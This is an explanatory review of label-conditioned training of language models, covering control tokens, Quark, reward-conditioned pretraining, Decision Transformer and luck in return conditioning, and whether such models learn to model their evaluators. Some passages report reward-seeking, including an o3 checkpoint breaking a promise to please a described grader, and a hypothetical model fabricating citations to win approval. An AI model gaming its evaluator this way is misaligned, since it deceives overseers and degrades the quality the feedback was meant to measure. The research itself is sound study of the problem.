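# Does conditioning language models on feedback labels teach them to model their evaluators?

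## Feedback labels, evaluators and what it means to model one

Label-conditioned training is a family of methods that use feedback to shape what a language model writes. An evaluator, such as a human rater or an automatic classifier, judges each piece of text in a collection. Developers put a short label recording the verdict in front of each piece and train the model on the labelled text. To get good text, they start the prompt with the favourable label and let the model continue.

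A model that can do this has learned something about which text gets which label. It may have learned what makes an answer good, or what makes this particular evaluator call an answer good. These differ wherever the evaluator makes mistakes.

### From next-token prediction to feedback

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It reads a passage as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position gives a probability to every token that could come next. The product of these is the probability of the whole passage, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

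$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the training text as probable as possible, whether or not the text is true. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments, private information and buggy code among the things that models learn to imitate from the internet.

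Feedback is the usual remedy, and the *evaluator* is whoever or whatever produces it: a person, a program that checks rules, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model. A reward model is a network that learns to reproduce human choices. In the common design that Lambert describes, developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single score r, and train it on pairs of answers so that the difference in scores predicts which answer people preferred. The trained network then does the scoring, so people's judgments affect the scores only indirectly.

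A *feedback label* is the token, number or written critique that records an evaluator's verdict on a piece of text. Korbak and colleagues used two control tokens, meaning "good" and "bad", and placed one before every sentence or line of code depending on whether its score passed a threshold. Their evaluators were all automatic: a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a checker for Python's style guide.

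None of these evaluators, including human raters, is a perfect measure of quality. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of the comparisons between one set of summaries. The summarising models copied whole sentences from the source. One explanation the researchers offer is that some labellers checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied text.

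### Three ways to use the same verdicts

The simplest use is filtering, which means discarding text the evaluator rates poorly and training on the rest. Korbak and colleagues dropped documents whose average score fell below a threshold and repeated the remaining ones several times to fill the training budget. Developers can also filter a model's own output. In what Lambert calls rejection sampling, the model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the model then trains on the highest-ranked answers. The objective is still ordinary next-token prediction, and the evaluator's judgments affect only which text is in the training set.

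Reinforcement learning from feedback has the model write text, collects a score for it, and shifts the weights so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Ziegler and colleagues trained on a modified reward,

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and ρ the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the original model, and β sets its strength. Without it, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best policy is to put all probability on the single highest-scoring text. The score in this set-up steers the weight updates from outside. It is not part of the text that the model reads.

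Label-conditioned training keeps both good and bad text and includes a verdict on each example as part of the text. The format was in use before it was applied to feedback. *CTRL* (2019) trained a model on raw text with a "control code" c in front, so that it learned p(x | c), the probability of the text x given the code. Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training, which uses a verdict in place of the code, and it cut undesirable output by up to an order of magnitude. The model still learns from the bad text, but as text that follows the "bad" marker.

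### A rater who likes citations

Suppose a rater marks an answer "good" if it cites a source and "bad" if it doesn't, without checking whether the source exists. The rater sees two answers to the same question. Answer A is correct but has no citation, and answer B is wrong but cites a made-up paper. The rater marks A "bad" and B "good".

A model of quality would predict the opposite labels. On many other answers, however, a model of quality and a model of the rater's opinion would predict the same label. Both would predict "good" for a correct answer with a genuine citation and "bad" for a wrong answer with no citation. If most of the training data looks like that, high accuracy at predicting labels doesn't show which of the two a language model has learned. Only items like A and B, where the verdict differs from the quality it is meant to measure, can show this. A collection of such items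 is a *disagreement set*.

This rater is exaggerated but not implausible. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by models with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers then had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an increase in an answer's standing (a coefficient of 0.273) as supporting ones (0.285). These results are correlational, and they concern irrelevant citations rather than invented ones.

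Experts responded differently to citations in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions and had access to the cited sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, although a wider spread of sources helped slightly. In a much smaller second dataset, raters with doctoral-level training marked answers down when in-text citations did not match the reference list. The studies differ in their raters, answers and statistical models, so access to sources is only one possible reason for the contrast. Still, the rater in the example resembles a casual voter more than a specialist.

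A language model acting as judge could have the same weakness, since it often has no way to look up a source. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) includes a test for this, which uses a prompt to generate fake book references with a random surname, year and page number.

### What "modelling the evaluator" can mean

To say that a model trained on this rater's labels "models the rater" could mean three quite different things.

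The weakest claim is that the model's probabilities encode the verdicts. Take answer B and compute how probable the model finds it after the "good" marker, then after the "bad" one. If B is more probable after "good", that counts as evidence that the rater would approve it, and Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a probability of approval. The *implicit evaluator* is the set of verdict probabilities computed this way. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used this calculation to make a small label-conditioned model into a classifier that steered the output of a larger one. The claim can be tested by comparing the computed verdicts with the evaluator's real ones on new text, especially on the disagreement set. A model that has learned the citation rater's judgments should rate B above A.

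We can infer little about a network's internals from its implicit evaluator. If we trained two separate networks, one on everything the rater approved and the other on everything the rater rejected, the Bayes calculation would work just as well across the pair. But neither network would have processed a label or the other's text, and it would be strange to say that either contains a model of the rater. A single label-conditioned network might work in much the same way, with one set of writing patterns for each label and no variable that represents "the rater would approve of this".

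The stronger claim is that the model contains an *evaluator representation*, an internal variable that tracks the evaluator's verdict, that researchers can read from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), and that changes the model's behaviour when they alter it. This definition is close to one that the philosopher Yetman (2025) defends in *Representation in large language models*. Yetman holds that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Carrying information is not enough. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but it does not represent the ink because nobody uses that information to navigate.

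Evidence for a representation therefore needs two parts. Researchers first train a probe, a simple classifier, to read the verdict from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that it may be left over from earlier processing and not used by anything downstream. So researchers also change the activations to see whether the output changes to match. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) recounts the standard success story, that of Othello-GPT, a model of the board game Othello. Probes could read the board state from its activations, and when researchers edited what the probes had found, the model's outputs changed as if the board were different.

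The two kinds of evidence do not always occur together. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from some activations that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping activations flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

With the citation rater, an experimenter could also easily find the wrong variable. This rater approves an answer if and only if it contains a citation, so an internal variable for "contains a citation" would match the verdicts perfectly and pass both tests, even though it has nothing to do with a rater. To distinguish it from a variable for approval, the experimenter needs an evaluator whose verdicts depend on several features at once, because a variable for approval would then have to combine them.

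The strongest claim is that the model acts on its representation of the evaluator in ways that could be exploited, or that serve the evaluator's approval at the expense of what the evaluator was supposed to measure. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, study a related property, *reward-seeking*. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it has an internal representation of whatever grades it and its beliefs about what earns a high grade shape its behaviour. To test whether changing those beliefs changes behaviour, they trained copies of a model on invented documents that described opposite grader preferences, then gave the copies a task that forced a choice between keeping a promise and finishing the work. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, broke the promise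 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. This is strong evidence that what the checkpoint had learned about its grader drove its behaviour. But because the checkpoint was trained with reinforcement learning, the result does not establish that labels in the training text would have the same effect.

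A model could have an evaluator representation and never use it in this way. It might use the representation only to predict ratings when a user asks for them. Altering the representation would then change the predicted ratings but not the model's answers to factual questions. Suspicious behaviour isn't enough to establish the claim either. If the label-conditioned model fabricates a citation after the "good" marker, it may only be continuing a pattern that usually followed that marker. Højmark and colleagues similarly point out that a model can reliably do what earns reward without having any internal concept of reward. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave identically.

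### Does the label add anything?

The probabilities of a label-conditioned model contain an implicit evaluator, but so do those of a pair of models, one trained only on approved answers and the other on all answers. The evaluator tends to approve answers to which the filtered model assigns a higher probability than the unfiltered model does.

Reinforcement learning leaves a similar trace. With the drift penalty in place, the best possible policy π* is the original model reweighted by the reward, as Korbak and colleagues show in their 2022 paper: π*(y | x) is proportional to ρ(y | x) exp(r(x,y)/β). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turn the equation round to get

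$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where Z(x) depends on the prompt alone and cancels when two answers to the same question are compared. Suppose training makes answer B four times as probable as it was and answer A half as probable. Then the reward for B exceeds the reward for A by β log 8, and anyone with access to both models can work this out. Rafailov and colleagues built a training method on the identity, one that fits a model directly to pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Their subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

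The identity holds exactly only at the optimum, which real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses the hypothesis that reinforcement learning from human feedback amounts to a kind of conditioning, and notes that explicit drift penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping early. Even so, researchers can look for the traces in both cases.

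Recovering the evaluator's verdict from the recipes above requires comparing two models, either from before and after training or trained on filtered and unfiltered data. A label-conditioned model holds both sides of that comparison in one set of weights, and a token in its input switches between them. It also trains on rejected text marked as rejected, which a filtered model never sees. These differences might lead the network to form a distinct variable for the evaluator's verdict, or they might produce only two styles of writing and a switch between them. A fair test of whether label conditioning teaches a model anything about the evaluator that filtering and reward training do not would hold the starting model, the texts and the verdicts fixed and vary only how training uses them.

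## Control tokens and reward-conditioned pretraining

The simplest form of label-conditioned training puts a control token in front of each piece of text. Developers can do this during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large text collection, or during finetuning, a shorter phase that adjusts an already trained model. The procedure is much the same in both cases:

1. Split the text into segments (sentences, lines of code or whole documents) and have the evaluator score each one.
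2. Turn each score into a label, either by checking it against a threshold or by sorting the scores into bands.
3. Put the label's token in front of the segment.
4. Train the model to predict the next token, as in ordinary training.
5. To generate text, supply the favourable token and let the model continue.

The loss in step 4 doesn't favour good text. That preference enters only in step 5, when a developer chooses which token to supply.

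### From source codes to reward tokens

The codes in *CTRL* recorded where a text came from. The researchers trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text from Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, 45 sections of Reddit and other sources. The model continued the opening words "A knife" as a scary story when the code was "Horror" and as a product review when it was "Reviews".

No evaluator judged this text, though the Amazon reviews came with star ratings that customers had given to the products. A developer could ask the model for a review with a rating of 1.0 and get a complaint about a flimsy case. The model could learn from these ratings how unhappy customers write, but not whether anyone thought a review was good.

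Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used tokens that stood for scores, and applied them to the model's own writing. Their algorithm takes a pretrained model p₀, a set of prompts, a scoring function r and a number of score bands K:

1. Make a copy of p₀ to train, called p_θ. Sample a continuation of each prompt from p₀, score it with r, and store the prompt, continuation and score in a pool.
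2. Sort the pool by score and cut it into K groups of equal size. Assign the lowest group the token r₁, the next r₂, and so on up to r_K.
3. Train p_θ to predict each continuation from its prompt and its group's token, with a penalty for drifting from p₀.
4. Sample a new continuation of each prompt with r_K in front, score it and add it to the pool.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat for a set number of rounds. Then use the model with r_K in front.

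In step 3 the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)\Big],$$

where D^k is the group with token r_k and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' next-token predictions are. The first term is ordinary next-token prediction with a label in the input.

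The algorithm sorts the pool again in every round, so a token's meaning changes during training. A continuation in the top fifth at the start may fall into the middle once the pool contains better ones. The top token therefore indicates a rank among the texts collected so far, and a model trained on it learns more about how the evaluator ranks texts than about any fixed standard.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 large with five bands. To reduce toxic output, they scored text with the Perspective API, a Google service that rates how toxic a comment is. They gave the model 10,000 harmless prompts and sampled 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 52% for the original model to 3.5%. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reduced it to 4.4%, and the PPO model's output was somewhat less fluent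 by an automatic measure.

*Quark* also calls its method a reinforcement learning algorithm, reasonably, because the training loop repeatedly samples new text from the model and has the evaluator judge it. A model trained on a fixed collection gets the evaluator's judgments only on text that other people wrote. If a model trained with *Quark* learns a lot about its evaluator, the repeated sampling could be as responsible as the labels.

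### Good and bad tokens throughout pretraining

Korbak and colleagues removed the loop and put their "good" and "bad" tokens into pretraining. They scored each segment xⁱ (a sentence or line of code) and gave it a token cⁱ, which was "good" if the score R(xⁱ) reached a threshold t and "bad" otherwise. The model learned to predict the whole labelled sequence, including the "good" and "bad" tokens. Earlier researchers had usually labelled whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that labelling segments worked substantially better.

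They compared this with ordinary training and with four other ways to use the same scores:

| Objective | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | log π(x) for all text |
| Conditional training | log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …) |
| Filtering | log π(x) for documents whose average score exceeds t, nothing for the rest |
| Unlikelihood | log π(xⁱ) for segments that score above t; for the rest, α Σ log(1 − π(token)), which makes each token less likely |
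| Reward-weighted regression | log π(xⁱ) · exp(R(xⁱ)/β) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | log π(token) · exp((R(xⁱ) − V)/β), where V is the network's own estimate of the score |

The three tasks were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information, and writing Python that follows the official style guide. The researchers trained a separate model with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens for each combination of task and objective. Both the models and the training data are tiny by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

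What counted as "bad" depended on the thresholds. For personal information and code, the threshold was zero, so a single detected item or style violation made a segment "bad". For toxicity, the researchers later explained that they labeled only about the safest 5% of sentences "good", and the cut-off Korbak and colleagues list corresponds to a toxicity probability of roughly 0.0006. Most of the "bad" sentences must therefore have been harmless. To predict text well from these labels, a model would have to pick up on differences few people would notice, between sentences the classifier scored as very safe and those it scored as merely safe.

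Even so, the tokens changed how toxic the models' text was. Text from the ordinary model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for text from the conditionally trained model after the "good" token. In reply to a reader's question, the researchers said their models tended to write toxic text after "bad", though they had not systematically compared the models' abilities after the two tokens.

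Conditional training had the best overall balance of the five, but filtering scored better on code style. Unlikelihood training sharply reduced toxicity but did little for the other two tasks. Conditional training slightly beat ordinary training on a reading test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. It did worse than ordinary training on programming problems, where only filtering matched ordinary training, when the model had 100 attempts at each problem.

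Advantage-weighted regression is the only one of these objectives that explicitly trains the network to estimate the evaluator's score. The estimate, V, comes from a small layer on top of the language model and shares all its other weights. Yet the objective did poorly, producing text that was only slightly better by the evaluator's standard than the ordinary model's. Evidently, a network can be trained to predict its evaluator's score without writing much better text by that standard. We should also be careful about inferring from good text that a network models its evaluator.

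#### Labels late in training

The researchers also tested whether developers could add feedback later in training. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of training and finetuned them with feedback for another 1.66 billion or 300 million tokens, respectively. Pretraining with labels did better on every task. For personal information, it scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 after the longer finetuning run and 0.0023 after the shorter one.

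In this comparison, the model pretrained with labels got them earlier, but it also saw at least twice as much labelled text. The finetuned models also had to adapt to new tokens, and both their scores and their general abilities dropped noticeably during the first 100 million tokens. The results show that labels throughout training work better than labels at the end, but not how much of the advantage comes from starting early.

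#### Hostile prompts

Korbak and colleagues tested the models against an adversary by having InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, write prompts that might provoke bad output. In each round they gave it four earlier prompts, favoring successful ones, and it wrote 20 more. The scores rose over ten rounds for every model trained with feedback, with no clear plateau.

Conditional training still helped a lot on toxicity. The worst prompts against the ordinary model were strings of insults, and its replies had an average toxicity of 0.96. The worst against the conditionally trained model reached 0.16. Results on the other two tasks were less reassuring. The most effective prompts the researchers list scored higher against the conditionally trained model than against the ordinary one, with 0.058 versus 0.036 for personal information and 0.71 versus 0.41 for code style. (The code figures include violations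 in the prompt itself.) A typical prompt for personal information was a line of email addresses. Although the "good" token came before the prompt, the prompt was full of the personal information that the token was supposed to exclude, and the model continued the list.

### Quality labels at current scale

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models with 7.5 to 12 billion parameters and changed its purpose from suppressing bad output to making models more capable. Its evaluator, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored each document for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency. The evaluator combined these into an overall score from 1 to 5 and wrote a critique of one or two sentences.

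The researchers then put either a label or the critique in front of the document. The labels ran from "[low]" to "[high]" and were ordinary text, so the model needed no new tokens. At test time they prompted the model with a label, or with a critique that another language model had written to describe excellent work in the relevant field. They could prompt the comparison model, which had ordinary training, with the same prefixes or with none.

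In one experiment, a 7.5-billion-parameter model was trained from scratch with labels on only the mathematics and code. It averaged 48.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 35.8 to 50.2. The score on one of the eight, a science test, fell by two points.

Part of this gain may have little to do with quality, because only mathematics and code had labels, so even "[low]" signalled that one of these subjects was coming. In a related experiment, the researchers started from a model that had already seen 95 billion tokens and labelled either all the data or only the mathematics and code, which made up about 15% of it. The average scores were almost identical, at 53.2 and 53.1, against 46.8 without labels. But on MATH, a set of competition problems, labelling everything raised the score only from 39.6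 to 39.8, while labelling only the two subjects raised it to 51.6. Cui and colleagues suggest that the judge's scores were noisier on general web text. The result is also consistent with the labels helping by marking the subject.

They also used the label-trained models without a label in front, and performance stayed close to that of ordinary training. So the benefit came from being able to ask for the kind of text that the judge rated highly, rather than from a general improvement in the models. A network could produce such text on request with separate writing patterns for each label.

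Critiques raised the average further, from 53.1 to 55.7, but the extra points could simply reflect a more helpful prompt. The ordinary model also improved when prompted with critiques, from 46.8 to 49.6. Measured against the matching baseline, training with labels gained 6.3 points and training with critiques gained 6.1. These results therefore don't show that a written explanation teaches a model more about its evaluator than a single word does.

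When Cui and colleagues continued training on a collection of code with critiques attached, scores rose from 35.7 to 45.9 on one programming benchmark, HumanEval, but fell from 49.6 to 47.5 on another, MBPP. They attribute the drop to the rubric, which was written for general prose and doesn't cover correctness, modularity or efficient algorithms. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same critiques produced the gain on HumanEval. MBPP scores also fell, from 60.0 to 55.3, when they used simple labels on a larger model that had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens.

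The advantage was smaller in supervised finetuning, where the model learns from example conversations. Averages on three datasets rose by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The examples in these datasets were carefully selected, so the judge rates most of them highly and its labels vary less.

#### Scores without a favourable prompt

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, also put quality scores before documents, but they tested their models with an empty prefix to see whether the scores made learning itself faster. They found no effect with scores rounded to three levels. With scores given to one decimal place, a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

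Web addresses gave the same speed-up as the finer scores, even though they contain no verdict from an evaluator. Five new tokens with no assigned meaning also recovered part of the gain. A detailed prefix helps a model predict what comes next, whether or not it comes from an evaluator. So although the finer scores contain more of the evaluator's opinion, their speed-up doesn't show that models benefit from learning that opinion in detail.

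### Tags inside harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a single label, a token meaning "potentially unsafe content". They inserted this token at random positions, amounting to 5% of the passage's length, in every passage their evaluator flagged. Safe text had no token, so there was no favourable label to supply when generating.

They steered the model with a modified beam search. Standard beam search keeps several candidate continuations and repeatedly extends the most probable ones. Before each selection, the modified version checks how likely the model is to produce the warning token next, and discards the half of the candidates where this is most likely. It then keeps the most probable of the rest, as usual. The probability of the warning token thus guides generation, as the "good" token does elsewhere.

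The tags were one part of a larger programme for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Maini and colleagues measured how often the model complied with harmful requests after harmless finetuning on mathematics, which often weakens safety training. The rate was 38.8% for a model trained on raw web text. Training on only the safest text raised it to 43.8%. Rewriting harmful passages with context and including examples of refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. Adding the tags and the modified search lowered it further, to about 8%.

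Adding tags only during finetuning left the rate at about 30%. Maini and colleagues take this as evidence that tags are needed from the start. But the model with late tags had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten passages and refusals, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested the effect of timing by introducing the same tags and rewritten data at the start of a 600-billion-token run, or after 20% or 60% of it. The modified search worked best when the tags were present from the start. With ordinary sampling, models were usually safest when the changes came after an initial period of safe text. Long exposure to a label therefore seems to help with steering by that label in a way that it doesn't help general good behaviour.

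They also found that probes could separate safe from unsafe text more cleanly in models that had received the interventions earlier, especially with tags. Few other studies have examined the internals of label-trained networks. The result shows that information about safety is easier to read from these networks, but not that they use it, and the rewritten text could have contributed to the difference.

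### Labels that describe without judging

Some recent models use the same format, but with labels that describe a document without judging it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large open model, was pretrained with each document's content type, language, domain and source placed before its text.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) took description much further in *Steerable by Design*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into thousands of more interpretable features, to identify what each stretch of text was about. They built a vocabulary of 844 labels from these features and trained a model with about 3 billion parameters to write text with some features present and others absent.

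Their explanation of why this helps is also relevant to the hostile prompts above. Suppose the training text mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without labels has to infer the source from the text so far. Its next-token prediction averages what would follow on Wikipedia and on Reddit, weighted by how likely each source seems. Whoever writes the context can change those weights, and a few chatty sentences may be enough to produce a Reddit style. If the source is part of the input, the model no longer has to infer it. Castillo and colleagues went further and passed the labels through a separate part of the network that the text cannot alter. When an attacker added text designed to cancel the steering, their model kept 92% of the steering effect, compared with 73% for a model finetuned to read a list of the same labels in its prompt.

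These labels give precise and robust control, though they don't record anyone's approval. A model could learn to follow any label that reliably accompanies a certain kind of text, so its response to "good" and "bad" tokens is weak evidence that it has learned anything about an evaluator.

### Whose verdicts the labels record

Almost every label in these experiments came from a program:

| Work | Evaluator | Origin of its standard |
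|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Perspective API; a sentiment classifier | Google's definition of a toxic comment; a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment |
| Korbak and colleagues | Detoxify, a toxicity classifier; Scrubadub, a detector of personal information; pycodestyle, a style checker | A dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity; search patterns and a name recogniser; Python's style guide |
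| Fan and colleagues | A simple regression model | 410,000 documents scored by Llama 3 70B |
| Maini and colleagues | Qwen 2.5-7B and a smaller classifier, whichever gave the higher risk score | A scoring rubric and examples scored by GPT-4o-mini |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | A general rubric for text quality |

People wrote the rubrics and style rules, and labelled the comments used to train some of the classifiers, but they didn't judge the text that the language models learned from. If these models learned to model an evaluator, that evaluator was a classifier, a set of rules or another language model, and they would have learned its mistakes too.

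How much this matters depends on how closely the program agrees with people. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced the prompts that Lu and colleagues used for training, includes a small check of the Perspective API. Three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and agreed with the service on 88%. The service was less reliable on machine-written text, which is what *Quark* uses it to score. On 100 texts by GPT-2, agreement was 80%, and the correlation between the researchers' judgments and the service's scores was 0.65, compared with 0.83 on the web documents.

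Lu and colleagues used the Perspective API both to supply the labels and to measure their results, and Korbak and colleagues likewise tested their models with the scorers they had trained on. Such figures show how well a model satisfies the scorer. Lu and colleagues also asked people to compare outputs, and on the toxicity prompts the human ratings showed a smaller difference than the API's scores. By the API's measure, their *Quark* model was about ten times less likely to produce a toxic continuation than one that other researchers had trained further on non-toxic text (3.5% against 36%). Human raters chose each model's output as the less toxic one equally often, in 12% of comparisons. The two measures differ because the API's figure counts the worst of 25 attempts, which a person comparing two texts will rarely see. On a separate set of story prompts, people preferred the *Quark* model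 by 16% to 10%.

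## Conditioning on returns, hindsight instructions and written critiques

A control token such as "good" represents one of a few possible verdicts. Other forms of label-conditioned training use richer labels, such as an amount of reward, a rewritten instruction or a written critique. These labels can contain more information about the evaluator for a model to learn from.

### Rewards as commands

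Using reward amounts as labels comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions in an environment, such as a game, and collects rewards. Many of these algorithms learn to predict how much reward each action will lead to and choose the action with the highest predicted reward. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the reward an input instead. The agent's network receives a command to collect a certain amount of reward within a certain time, and outputs an action.

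The training examples come from the agent's own past. For any two moments in its history, we can add up the reward it collected between them. Its actions in that period show one way to collect that much reward in that much time, and the network learns to output those actions when given that command. A history of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such pairs of moments, so even an agent that has performed badly has plenty to train on. To get good performance, the developer commands a high reward, which Schmidhuber suggests could be twice the most the agent has ever collected.

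Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied a similar idea to recorded episodes, using the same kind of network as a GPT language model. Their label at each step t is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

If an episode has three steps with rewards of 0, 2 and 3, the returns-to-go are 5, 5 and 3. The network reads the episode as a sequence of returns, states (what the agent observes) and actions,

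$$(\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat R_T, s_T, a_T),$$

and learns to predict each action from what comes before it. To use the trained network:

1. Choose a high target return, such as an expert's score, and put it before the first state.
2. Let the network output an action, and carry it out.
3. Subtract the reward received from the target, add the new target and the new state to the sequence, and go back to step 2 until the episode ends.

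Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of finding the shortest path through a graph, where the agent loses one point for each step until it reaches its goal. They trained a model only on random walks, but it produced the shortest paths when they asked for the highest possible return at each step.

On simulated locomotion tasks, where an expert scores 100, the decision transformer averaged 74.7. Conservative Q-learning, a strong conventional algorithm, averaged 63.9, and copying the recorded actions without labels averaged 46.4. The results were less consistent on Atari, where the decision transformer was competitive with Q-learning on three of four games but scored 15 to its 104 on Qbert.

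Chen and colleagues also tried filtering, copying only the best-scoring 10%, 25% or 40% of the recorded data. With the best cut-off, this did about as well as the decision transformer in most of the locomotion tasks. The labels may have done little more in those tasks than let the network pick out the good episodes, though they did spare the developers from finding the cut-off by trial and error.

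The loss in this method covers only the actions, so the network learns what agents tended to do when a return of 5 followed, but it doesn't have to learn how likely a return of 5 is. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from also training the network to predict returns. The training data also provides little information about how to act when the requested return is higher than any in the dataset. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance follows the target up to about the best return in the dataset and then falls sharply.

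### Lucky outcomes

Return conditioning can also fail when the requested return is in the data. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that always returns 6 and a gamble that returns 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. In the data, the agent chose each option half the time. What happens if we train a model on this data and ask for a return of 10?

The answer follows from a formula in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022). With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the trained agent chooses action a in state s with probability

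$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)},$$

where g is the requested return and β(a | s) is how often the recorded agent took the action. The safe action never pays 10, so its probability is zero. The gamble's probability is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. The agent always gambles and earns 1 on average, when it could have earned 6.

Asking for 6 would solve the problem here, but the developer would need to know that 6 is the best achievable average. Sometimes no request works, as in another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues in which every episode returns either 1 or 0. Suppose the better action returns 1 nine times in ten but makes up only a tenth of the data, while the worse action returns 1 one time in ten and makes up the rest. Each action then accounts for the same number of successes, so an agent asked for 1 chooses each half the time and averages 0.5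 instead of 0.9. This is still well above the recorded agent's average of 0.18.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the agent can fall short. Suppose an episode has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the chance that the environment departs from its normal response to an action is at most ε. Suppose also that at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes from each starting state have the requested return. If the agent updates its target as in the steps above, then

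$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return achieved} \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

If the environment is deterministic, ε is zero and the agent gets the return the developer requests. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens as the requested return becomes rarer, and exceptionally high returns are usually rare.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) confirmed that the problem occurs in trained networks. In its gambling task, one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other two give negative rewards on average. Return conditioning averaged −0.02 even at its best, while conservative Q-learning reached the maximum of 1. More data wouldn't help, because the network has correctly learned which actions came before a win.

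Their remedy is to label each episode with the average return of a group of episodes instead of its own return. They train a network to form these groups by what the agent did, so that the groups contain no information about luck. In the example with the safe action, the gamble would get the label 1 whether it won or lost, and asking for 6 would produce the safe action. This method reached the maximum on the gambling task and raised the score on the puzzle game 2048 from 0.57 to 0.81. Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected rewards as commands in random environments.

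### When the chance lies in the rater

When a language model writes a single answer, the randomness in its label comes mainly from the evaluator. Ziegler and colleagues found that human raters often disagree, so a label depends partly on who gives it.

The same gamble arises when a language model is conditioned on raters' scores. Suppose raters score answers from 0 to 10. A plain, correct answer always gets 6. A provocative answer gets 10 from the one rater in ten who loves it and 0 from everyone else. When prompted for a 10, a model trained on these scores will write the provocative answer every time, and its average score will be 1.

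The network could avoid this only by estimating the average score of each kind of answer and ignoring the requested score. The objective doesn't favour that, because the loss is lowest when the network reproduces the answers that received a 10, including those that got it by luck.

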